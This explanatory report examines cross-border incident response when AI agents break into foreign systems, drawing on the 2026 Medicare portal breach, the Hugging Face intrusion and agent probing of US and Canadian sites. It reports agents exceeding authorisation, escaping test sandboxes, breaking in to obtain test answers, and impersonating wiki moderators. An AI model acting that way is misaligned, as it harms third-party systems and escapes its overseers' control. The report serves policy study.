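# Cross-border incident response when one country's AI system harms another's infrastructure

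## The parties, the kinds of incident and the questions a response must answer

Cross-border incident response is the work that governments, companies and security teams do when a computer system run from one country breaks into or damages systems in another. States developed most of their rules and habits for this work with human hackers in mind. But in 2026, AI systems entered other people's computers without being told to by a human. In June, an agent run by OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, got into an Australian government portal for health statistics, though it did little harm. If it had cut off a city's electricity, Australia would have needed to know what it could demand, from whom, and on what legal ground.

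### What an agent is, and who can see it at work

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions on computers, choosing its own steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an agent usually has a goal, often written in ordinary language, tools (a web browser, a memory, control of a computer) and code that connects the tools to the model. The model drafts a plan, picks a tool, uses it, reads the result and chooses the next step. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) notes that an agent can chain dozens of actions with no human input.

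The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) treats this loop as the defining feature. A single chatbot answer lacks it, and so does a fixed script, which repeats the same steps whatever happens. The distinction matters for responsibility because somebody wrote every step of a script, while the people who give an agent a task may not learn what steps it took unless they read the record afterwards.

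Whoever ran the agent holds that record. A lab, meaning a company that develops and runs advanced AI models, can keep the text of the task, the version of the model, each command and each reply. The victim sees only the requests that arrive, the accounts used and the files opened. Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets, was in that position in July 2026. From more than 17,000 logged events, its staff could rebuild the timeline of an intrusion, list the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and conclude that an autonomous agent system was behind it. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company did not know which model was involved. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own.

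Both companies have their headquarters in the United States, so no foreign ministry had to get involved. But the logs would have been no clearer if the victim had been abroad. Csernatoni and Pawlak point out that agents often have no visible marker to distinguish them from human users. Schemes to give each agent a verifiable identity are still proposals.

Labs can also lack information about an incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested reporting criteria on ten AI incidents and found a class of cases in which the developer can observe the triggering event but not the damage, which happens on someone else's systems, so no single party sees both. A lab may also hold evidence it has not examined. OpenAI documented the Australian intrusion almost two months late, after a review of past runs, which number in the billions according to Information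 Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Governments are no better placed. Outsiders know especially little about the systems that labs use only internally, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a lab's own government can be one of those outsiders.

### Home, harmed and host states

One incident can involve three countries. The home state is the country where the lab is based. It can usually order the lab to hand over records, and any complaint between governments will go to it first. The harmed state is the country whose infrastructure the agent entered or damaged. A host state is a third country whose servers or networks the agent ran on or passed through.

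Host states are easy to overlook, but they matter early in a response because the first address a victim finds in its logs may belong to a machine in a country with no other connection to the incident. During the Hugging Face intrusion, the models got into four accounts on four outside services. OpenAI reported that they used one as a relay for outgoing traffic and another to store data. Authorities in the countries hosting such machines may have the power to seize the logs but not know that the machines were involved.

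### Three kinds of incident

Incidents also differ in who intended the intrusion, and in some nobody did. OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, and had made them less likely to refuse requests so that it could measure their full ability. The models had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an intermediary server. According to OpenAI, they found an unknown flaw in that server and moved through the company's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Alston & Bird (2026), a US law firm, distinguishes the case from earlier AI hacking because apparently no malicious person started it, and no human directed it step by step.

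An incident can be unintended and still result in large part from decisions that people made, and a harmed state will want to examine those decisions. OpenAI meant its models to hack and had set them to do so with safeguards off, but it did not intend them to hack the victim. Lowenstein Sandler, another US law firm, discusses the OpenAI case together with disclosures by Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, and by the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government. All three incidents arose during testing. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the model provider's cyber safeguards. It reports that no agent escaped its sealed test environment, but the code-hosting site GitHub reportedly confirmed a breach of its terms of use. The institute is part of a government, which changes the legal position considerably.

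In a second kind of incident, a private person misuses an agent or a chatbot. The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026) reports that a user told Claude, in Spanish, to act as an elite hacker, find weaknesses in Mexican government networks and write programs to exploit them. The user obtained a large store of tax and voter records, according to the Israeli security startup Gambit Security.

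States use agents as well. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and traced to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite an estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work without human guidance. The people behind the campaign still intended the result, so a high degree of autonomy does not make an incident unintended.

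At first, a victim often cannot tell these situations apart. The Mexican case looks like private crime, but the user is unidentified and could in principle work for a state. Hugging Face wrote of an "attacker", reported the matter to law enforcement, and wrongly guessed that the model was either a commercial one tricked into ignoring its safety rules or a freely downloadable one without any. Responders have to begin work, and perhaps accuse someone, before they know what kind of incident they are dealing with.

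Unintended incidents are the main subject of what follows because they fit existing rules worst. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, argue that international norms for cyberspace presume that actions result from human intent, and that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all depend on being able to identify that intent. The claim is too strong for due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps against serious harm to other states from its territory, because a state can be careless without anyone having meant harm. But it fairly describes how officials and investigators approach an intrusion, since they look for a culprit and a motive.

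The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* treats autonomous systems as tools that people use to achieve effects, and judges legality mainly by the nature and extent of those effects. On this view, an incident caused by an AI system is not a new kind of incident. The approach works well for a state's own offensive operation, because the planners generally know what effects to expect. It helps much less when the operator was running a test and had never heard of the victim.

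### Critical infrastructure and response teams

How seriously a state takes an intrusion depends partly on which system the agent entered. Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger a population or an economy, such as power, water and hospitals. No treaty fixes a common list, so each state draws up its own, based on what it depends on and which operators it wants to place under special security duties. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, as amended in 2021, covers eleven sectors, including space technology but not government. A 2024 US presidential memorandum lists sixteen sectors. It has no separate entry for space, but it includes dams, commercial sites such as stadiums, and government services and facilities. A break-in at a government website could therefore count as an attack on critical infrastructure in the United States but as an ordinary security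 breach in Australia, even if the agent did the same thing in both countries.

A response team, known as a CERT or CSIRT, usually deals with the intrusion first. These teams handle computer security incidents for a country, a sector or an organisation. Their work has four parts, which overlap in practice.

- It detects the intrusion. At Hugging Face, software that uses a language model to sort security alerts picked out the signals that belonged together.
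- It contains the damage, by closing the way in and cancelling stolen credentials.
- It recovers, which for Hugging Face meant rebuilding the machines the intruder had taken over.
- It learns from the event. Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week; the intruder had spread through its systems over a weekend.

The team can do all of this without knowing who was responsible. It can restore electricity, for example, without knowing whose agent cut it off, though it would help to know whether the agent is still running. Response teams in different countries also have working relations with one another, and can often cooperate faster than their governments can.

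### Binding law and voluntary norms

Once governments start talking to each other, much depends on whether a rule binds them. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that have joined it. Customary international law is unwritten and grows out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. It binds all states, with a narrow exception for a state that objected persistently while the rule was forming. One customary rule requires a state to make good the injury caused by its own unlawful acts. Voluntary norms, such as the United Nations norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, are standards of conduct that states have endorsed politically without accepting them as law.

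A state that breaks binding law must stop the violation and repair the harm. The injured state can press for this through an international court with jurisdiction, or through countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps taken to bring the offender back into compliance. Even then, enforcement is weak. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* notes that there is no central enforcer and that political divisions often prevent the UN Security Council from acting. A state that ignores a voluntary norm risks criticism and poorer relations, but it owes no compensation for doing so.

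States agree that international law applies to their conduct in cyberspace, as the Australian Army Research Centre records, but they still disagree about how it applies, including which rules are binding law and which are voluntary norms. Just Security writes that international law "arguably" obliges states to exercise care when they let companies develop and deploy agents on their territory. After a serious incident, the harmed state's lawyers would probably call that duty binding law, while the home state's lawyers would be tempted to call it a voluntary norm.

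International law applies mostly to states, not companies. A lab is subject mainly to the national law of its home state, and possibly to that of the countries where its AI agent ran or did damage. The home state is not automatically responsible for the lab's conduct, since, according to Just Security, an AI agent's acts are not directly attributable to a state.

### The grid case

The Australian breach is real, but it is too minor to test the rules much. The grid case is a hypothetical example of a severe incident.

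A lab in state A tests an agent on servers it rents in state C. To finish its task, the agent enters the control software of the company that operates state B's electricity grid. Two million customers lose power for six hours, and the loss is US$300 million, or US$150 a customer. Nobody at the lab ordered or wanted this. Neither the lab nor the government of A knows about it until B asks.

In the terms used so far, A is the home state, B the harmed state and C the host state. The test, the agent that goes outside it to complete its task, and the victim with no connection to the lab all follow the Hugging Face incident. The power cut is speculative. Grid operators restrict which programs on the network can operate their switches. Yazdinejad and colleagues say that automated defence systems for substations are typically not allowed to alter safety-critical equipment without human authorisation.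 An intruder with an operator's login might pass for the authorising human, but it is hard to tell from outside how often that would work on a real grid.

### The questions for both cases

A government in the position of Australia, or of state B, needs answers to five questions.

1. Whose system was it? The answer is an identification, the factual finding of which model, run by whom, carried out the intrusion. B starts with little more than some addresses in C.
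2. Who must say so? In the Australian case the lab eventually came forward. In the grid case it has nothing to report until it checks its own records, and B may not know which lab to ask.
3. Whom can the harmed state hold responsible? The candidates include the lab, members of its staff and the home state. Reaching the home state usually takes attribution, the legal finding that conduct counts as the conduct of a state. Security specialists often use that word for identification as well, which causes confusion: B could prove beyond doubt that the lab's agent caused the power cut and still have no claim that A did it. A's own failure to take care would be a separate complaint.
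4. What proof can the harmed state get? The lab's records are in A or under A's control, the rented servers are in C, and B has no authority to search in either country.
5. Who pays? After the Australian breach there was little physical damage to pay for. B has a bill for US$300 million.

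## The breach of an Australian government portal in June 2026

Services Australia administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It also ran the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers could look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent looking for one such figure got into a non-public part of the site. According to Reuters' *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026), this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent took little of value. Nobody in Australia noticed the intrusion, and the government learned of it from OpenAI almost twelve weeks later.

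The dates are unusually well documented. On 23 November, at a senator's request, Minister for Government Services Katy Gallagher tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age used them to build a timeline, with times given in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

### From the intrusion to the announcement

OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI sets its models many such questions so that they learn to find and interpret published statistics, according to the company's later statement, much of which Gibson (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. The experimental model was meant only for internal use and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It had difficulty finding the figure. It tried and failed to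 get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. Then, between about 4 and 5am on 19 June, it entered the Services Australia portal.

OpenAI found the intrusion only when its staff reviewed past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident in July. Its security team had documented what happened by 12 August, 54 days after the intrusion. The company waited another 29 days, until 2.42am on 10 September, to email an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public.

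Services Australia's staff checked that inbox once a day. They did not notice the email on Thursday and began to deal with it at 2.12pm on Friday, almost 36 hours after it arrived. On Monday the agency's cybersecurity team started checking whether the weakness OpenAI had described was real, and its chief information security officer warned other executives of "a potential vulnerability". The team confirmed the weakness on Tuesday 15 September.

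The Guardian reported some of the next steps, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a website that follows incidents involving AI agents. Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, on 15 September but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the email of 10 September had offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

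The National Cyber Security Coordinator, who is supposed to coordinate the government's response to serious cyber incidents, heard about the intrusion nine days after the email, as did the Prime Minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute. By then, government staff were also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready to.

Officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. Gallagher said that until then the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had been doing. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time, while in New York for the UN General Assembly. He had just spoken by telephone with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government, and that the way it had done so was unacceptable.

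The announcement came 97 days after the intrusion. OpenAI took 54 days to document the intrusion because its monitoring failed, then chose to wait another 29 days before telling Australia. The Australian government took the remaining 14 days. Albanese therefore had good reason to blame the company for most of the delay, though his own officials could have told his office several days sooner.

OpenAI may also have missed a chance to raise the matter at a high level. According to Bot Mutiny, Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Altman earlier in September and said Altman had not mentioned it.

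### Why reports give different dates

Press reports date the breach to 18 June, 19 June or 18 July. The two June dates almost certainly refer to the same moment in different time zones. 4am on 19 June in Canberra was 11am on 18 June in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Albanese used 18 June, and many reports followed him.

An Associated Press story, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026), dates the breach to July, which is most likely an error. OpenAI and the Australian government both place it in June, and a later Associated Press story, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (ABC News, 2026), gives the date as 18 June.

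The time difference also affects the count of days. Bot Mutiny counts 84 days between breach and notice, from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email. The email left California on the morning of 9 September, so the gap was 83 days if both dates are taken from the same time zone. The extra day doesn't matter here, but it could under a law that gives a company, say, 72 hours to report. Investigators who compare logs from two countries also have to agree on one time zone before they can match a victim's records to a lab's.

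### What the agent reached

The portal held aggregate figures, and neither OpenAI nor the government has found any sign that the agent accessed an individual's medical records. Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since been made public. Albanese said there was no evidence that the wider network had been compromised. The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems.

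OpenAI's account of what the agent took changed, however. In its email of 10 September, the company said the model had read portions of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. It said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (such as passwords and keys), deleted data or set up continuing access. But its public statement at the end of September, as Gibson reproduces it, listed credentials among what the model had retrieved.

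This is probably the most important difference between the two accounts for a security team. Stolen credentials can open other systems until somebody cancels them, and a team that has read that none were taken has less reason to hurry. It is unclear which credentials these were, whether they would have worked anywhere else, or when OpenAI found out. If OpenAI knew before 22 September, an earlier call from Services Australia might have brought the correction sooner.

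The portal was not the only Australian system involved. OpenAI's statement lists three others:

- At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model used a public crime-mapping tool and received technical material such as system settings and operational logs, but no individual's crime records.
- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents retrieved reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI considers it unclear how much of this the department meant to be accessible.
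- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public already. Their attempts to get past access controls failed.

The number of websites known to be affected kept rising. By 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Reports of a sixth followed within days. Two of the bodies on OpenAI's list belong to state governments, which have their own ministers and security staff, so even within Australia there was no obvious single office to notify.

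OpenAI decided that its agent's activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its criterion for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access", according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). That explanation fits the downloads well enough, but it fits the failed attempts to get past access controls much less well. A government would probably want to hear about those attempts too, especially when the same agent went on to break into another agency's system. OpenAI, whose agent had made the attempts, also decided whether to disclose them.

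### OpenAI's explanation and apology

In a post dated 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and conceded that its models had accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not authorised to, and that it should have handled its response better. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, flew to Australia and repeated the apology before a parliamentary committee on AI on 6 October. In his opening statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), he said the models had done things "they were not directed to" during internal training and evaluation.

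Both times, OpenAI said it had delayed because it wanted to establish the facts and give the agencies a full account. This reason has some merit, because a hasty warning can be wrong and the company was searching about 50 petabytes of old records. By October it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the search and had notified more than 100 organisations around the world.

But this argument fails because OpenAI's 29-day wait did not produce a full account. Its email was five paragraphs long, and what it said about credentials conflicted with what the company published less than three weeks later. Services Australia could have closed the portal in August with only the name of the affected system and a rough description of the weakness. Kwon conceded the point to the committee, saying the company had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", and to make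 sure that several parts of a government hear.

OpenAI's choice of address is easier to defend than Albanese's remarks suggest. Organisations publish such inboxes so that outsiders can report weaknesses, and a security researcher who had found this one would have written to the same place. But OpenAI's own system had been inside the server, which gave the company reason to telephone, or at least to check after a day or two that somebody had read the message.

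Kwon also accepted a suggestion from the committee that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, even though he called the intrusion "not super-sophisticated". Hugging Face had detected its intruder without knowing whose it was, whereas in Australia the lab knew about the intrusion and the victim did not. Any response therefore depended on OpenAI searching its old records and disclosing what it found.

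Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and now gives its models stored copies of web pages. OpenAI also maintains that its current monitoring would have caught the Australian activity and alerted a member of staff for urgent review. If the monitoring works as described, it would address the 54 days in which the company had not documented the intrusion. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), the company also promised a local response task force and money for Australia's cyber defences.

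### The government's rapid review

On the day of the announcement, the government ordered a review of whether existing laws, governance and information-sharing were fit for an incident involving AI. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* name Services Australia, the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator as partners.

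The reviewers were largely the bodies whose conduct was in question. Services Australia had taken twelve days to contact OpenAI, and the Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute had been left out for nine days. An outside inquiry might have been harsher, but the reviewers did plainly criticise the government's coordination.

The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, less than seven weeks after the review began. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), it initially released them without the findings. The proposals in the full report, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, include mandatory reporting by AI companies and options for a "failure to prevent" offence.

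The reviewers judged that OpenAI's "initial timeliness and method of disclosure were inadequate", but described the company's engagement since then as constructive. They accepted that AI developers can see more of their models' behaviour than anyone else, and concluded that Australia has to rely on cooperation with developers, backed by requirements for prompt and detailed information.

The reviewers found that Australia had well-designed and tested procedures for malicious cyber activity, but that these were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure whether the incident was new, or how new. As a result, the government as a whole did not consider early on what the incident meant for policy, regulation and strategy.

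The tabled emails suggest how this came about. OpenAI's message reported that the portal had a weakness and that a foreign company's AI agent had already used it. The message was described as a "security vulnerability" and arrived in an inbox meant for vulnerabilities, so the staff who opened it confirmed the weakness and worked on closing it. Analysts in a round-the-clock operations centre continued overnight. The technical work was reasonable, if not fast. Finding out what the agent had done, and who else in government should know about it, was a separate job that moved much more slowly.

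The usual measures of severity would not have helped either. A response team deciding whether to alert a minister typically wants to know how hostile the intruder is, whether it is still inside and how much it took. OpenAI's email was reassuring on all three points. The intruder belonged to a well-known company that was offering to help, it had left, and it had apparently taken no personal data. The breach was minor by these measures. It became a matter for the Prime Minister because an AI agent had broken into a government system while trying to answer a question about skin medicines, which a procedure that grades incidents by malice and damage does not take into account.

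When Albanese announced the breach after the briefing, he said he assumed there had been commercial reasons for an AI investigation of spending on medicines. But several days later, OpenAI said in a statement that the question about spending was one of a large stock of training exercises.

The reviewers want technical agencies to share information sooner with the Coordinator and the rest of the government. They also recommend that Australia encourage AI companies to set up research and safety work in the country, "to maximise leverage" with them. The Australian government has few direct ways to pressure a company whose staff, computers and records are in the United States.

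### The missing home state

The United States was the home state, but its government has no role in press accounts of the response. Albanese complained directly to Altman, Services Australia dealt with OpenAI's staff, and a parliamentary committee questioned Kwon. Australia and the United States are treaty allies that share intelligence closely, so Australia may well have told the US government in private. But as far as is publicly known, Australia did not ask it to investigate, secure OpenAI's records or pressure the company.

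It had little need to, because OpenAI had admitted the intrusion, briefed officials and sent an executive to Australia. It is also doubtful that the US government could have added much in the early weeks. Smalley and Greig report that over the same summer, OpenAI's agents tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website, and copied public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission without authorisation from their trainers.

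### How far the case works as a test

The Medicare case is strong evidence about notice because conditions were about as favourable as they could be. The lab was willing to report the breach, the two countries are friendly and share a language, and the victim had a working address for reports. The first message still took 83 days to arrive. Notice would probably come no sooner if the lab had something to lose by coming forward, or if the harmed state were on bad terms with the lab's home state.

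The lesson about coordination applies less directly to the grid case, where two million people lose power and state B's government goes into emergency mode within minutes. The incident would reach the top even if no official recognised that it was novel. The danger instead is that B's security agencies would be looking for an enemy, and an email from a foreign lab explaining that its agent had caused the outage by accident might go to a tip-off inbox that nobody was reading that day. B would also be unlikely to get such an email in time, because the power is back after six hours, whereas OpenAI took 54 days to document what its agent had done.

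The case offers very little guidance on remedy. Australia had to close a portal and move data, and it lost a good deal of staff time. OpenAI offered money and a task force voluntarily, not as compensation required by law. In November it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Australia did not have to prove whose agent was involved, obtain records from an unwilling company or hold another government responsible. B might have to do all three, with US$300 million at stake.

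The case is also known only because the lab looked for it. Anthropic told the committee that it had also searched and had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. No comparable information is available for labs that have not searched or have not published the results, and a government that finds an unexplained intruder in its logs has to trace the intrusion back to its source.

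## Identifying whose system did it

To identify the system behind an intrusion, investigators have to establish which machine the intrusion came from, which model carried it out, who operated the model and what instructions the operator gave. This factual task is separate from legal attribution to a state. The victim's logs help most with identifying the machine, but other parties hold most of the remaining evidence.

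| To establish | Typical evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | Network addresses, times of connection | The victim, then the company that hosts the machine |
| The model | Habits of wording and method; records of the model's output | The victim sees the habits; whoever runs the model has the records |
| The operator | Customer and payment records; activity logs that match the victim's | The hosting company and the operator |
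| The instructions | The text of the task; the record of the agent's steps | The operator, and seldom anyone else |

### Why one answer does not give the next

The machine used in an attack may belong to a bystander. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked from a computing environment used by a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Modal's technology chief said the customer had left an opening that let anyone on the internet run code there. The environment was tied to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym, the test the models were taking. An investigator who assumed that the machine's owner was also operating the models might have accused the test's creators.

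The maker of a model may not be its operator either. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a log of such accidents, quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which Irregular, an outside testing firm, was running an OpenAI model. Irregular meant to keep the exercise off the internet but set it up wrongly. The fictional target's name happened to match a real web address, and the model broke into the real site. CyberScoop reports a similar case at another testing organisation, where two models took 19 malicious actions in 10 of 122 runs. The models under test there included some from Anthropic and OpenAI, so a victim that correctly recognised a model but assumed its maker was operating it would have identified the wrong company.

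Outsiders can sometimes work out an intruder's instructions from what it went after. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggested they contained solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym problems. It inferred that the agents were trying to cheat on a test. This evidence supports OpenAI's explanation but did not come from OpenAI, which matters because a lab has an obvious interest in calling an intrusion an accident. State B in the grid case might have no such evidence, because an opened switch looks the same whether the agent was finishing a badly designed test or following an order to cut the power.

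### How Hugging Face and OpenAI matched their evidence

Hugging Face knew a great deal about the intrusion before it knew who was behind it. Its staff had recovered some of the agents' own logs from the environment at Modal while stopping the attack, according to the company's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that, after OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue wrote that his company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated. The disclosure of 16 July does not mention this suspicion. The agent's sophistication could not have singled out one lab. The model that did most of the work was an internal research prototype used by only a small number of OpenAI's staff, so nobody outside OpenAI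 could have recognised its behaviour.

OpenAI learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's disclosure, but it did not immediately connect the intrusion with its own models. The technical report that OpenAI later published gives the sequence:

- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity in OpenAI's research network. Staff linked it to an ExploitGym run but saw no connection with Hugging Face.
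- On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also come across the network name of an OpenAI server, and the same storage account.
- On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

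The shared credentials would have been fairly weak evidence on their own, because the agents had found some Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet, where another intruder could also have found them. The storage account was better evidence because Hugging Face had not mentioned it in its disclosure. Together with the server name, it made a coincidence unlikely. Neither company could have made the match so quickly alone, although Hugging Face had one clue that pointed to OpenAI. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the server name or how Hugging Face had interpreted it.

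OpenAI had also had several earlier chances to notice that something was wrong, some of which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were behaving unexpectedly, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that an intruder had taken control of an internal server, and they took the server offline. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents left their test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI concedes that some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

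When a harmed state asks a lab whether an agent was its own, the lab may sincerely answer "not as far as we know" and still be wrong. On 17 July, OpenAI had the records needed to answer Hugging Face's question while it was asking Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

The match would probably have happened even if Hugging Face had said nothing in public, though perhaps later. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert of 19 July, and the Hugging Face credentials its staff found the next day gave the company a separate reason to get in touch.

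### Identification from outside

Researchers without access to a lab's records have tried to identify AI agents from the traces the agents leave on public websites. Their best-known find is DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which a group of independent researchers published on collusion.wiki on 4 September, reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents that had used DseWiki to share answers to timed search tasks. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that roughly half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

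The agents' names were suggestive, but the same agents also impersonated the wiki's moderators. A better clue was that visitors connected with OpenAI's web addresses came to the wiki around the time the posting stopped. Accounts differ on which happened first. Nolan reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after the visits, which would suggest that OpenAI's staff found the agents and shut them down. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reports that employees began to visit after the activity had stopped, in which case they may only have been studying what had happened. According to the timeline in Willison, posting fell to zero on 22 June, followed by one last burst on another topic at the start of July. After Reuters reported the story, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

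Once one group of agents has been linked to a lab, researchers can look for others like it. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to an online group that says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. The method is good at showing that two sets of posts share a source, but it identifies that source only if somebody has correctly identified one of the sets by other means. A mistake in that first identification would carry over to every set linked to it.

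*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), written for the nonprofit AI research lab Transluce, gives two examples, with evidence that goes further in one than in the other. It relies largon records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. The agents had used the archive to fetch pages, and it had kept copies. The archive was a third party, and anyone could view its records. A victim who traced the requests would presumably have found a machine in Portugal.

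On 17 June, agents used the archive to send more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including a crude and unsuccessful hacking attempt. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Almost all of the tagged requests fitted a question about school counsellors and racial harassment in four southern states, which comes from DeepSearchQA, a public set of search problems from Google. The match is good evidence of the agents' task, but it doesn't identify the lab, because any lab can give its models public questions. The tag suggests that the agents were OpenAI's, though anyone could have added it. OpenAI has since said that its agents reached several US agency sites.

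The researchers had less evidence in the Canadian case. On 28 May and 9 June, 899 requests went through the same archive to the search service of Library and Archives Canada, apparently to find divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of them contained simple attacks, which seem to have failed. (Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026) gives the first date as 8 May, probably by mistake.) The use of the archive, the search for obscure facts and the probing for weaknesses all resembled earlier activity that the researchers had linked to OpenAI. They were still right not to identify OpenAI with confidence, because another lab's agents might well behave similarly if trained on similar tasks.

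Canada's cyber security centre found no sign that government systems had been compromised. *AI agents made failed hacking attempts on Canada's national archive* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials. Canada therefore still depended on the company's records to identify the system with confidence.

### How far a name and a log should move an investigator

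A calculation with invented numbers shows how a name and a matching log differ in weight as evidence. Suppose B's investigators begin with a 20 per cent probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that a certain lab's agent cut the power. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of finding that evidence if the lab's agent did it, divided by the chance of finding it if somebody else did.

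The investigators discover that the intruder created a user account with the lab's name in it. If the lab's own agents would do this half the time and other intruders one time in ten, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The odds become 5 to 4, or a probability of 56 per cent. B has good reason to telephone the lab, but nowhere near enough evidence to accuse it.

The lab then searches its records and finds commands that match B's logs to the second, including details that B has told nobody. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the lab would find and report such a match if its agent did it, and a 0.1 per cent chance if somebody else did. The match is then 900 times as likely if the lab's agent did it, which raises the odds to 1,125 to 1 and the probability to 99.9 per cent. The match alone would have raised B's estimate from 20 per cent to 99.6 per cent, so the account name adds little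 once the lab reports the match.

Names also become weaker evidence as more people learn about them. Anyone who has read about the German wiki knows what to call an account to cast suspicion on OpenAI. If other intruders used the lab's name 40 per cent of the time, the ratio would fall to 1.25, and finding the name would move B only from 20 to 24 per cent.

A lab's admission is much stronger evidence than its denial, which B should weigh by how much it trusts the lab's search. If the lab searches and reports no match, B's estimate drops from 56 to 11 per cent on the original figures. If a lab whose system did it would find and admit a match only half the time, the estimate drops only to 38 per cent, and B should keep the lab on its list.

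### Impostors and models that no lab logs

An intruder can easily leave false names, tags and phrases. A criminal might do this to direct police toward a lab, or a state might do it to start a dispute between two others. A model can also misidentify itself by accident if it was trained on text from another company's chatbot. Faking a match with a lab's private records is much harder, because the impostor would have to get into the lab's systems or know what they contain.

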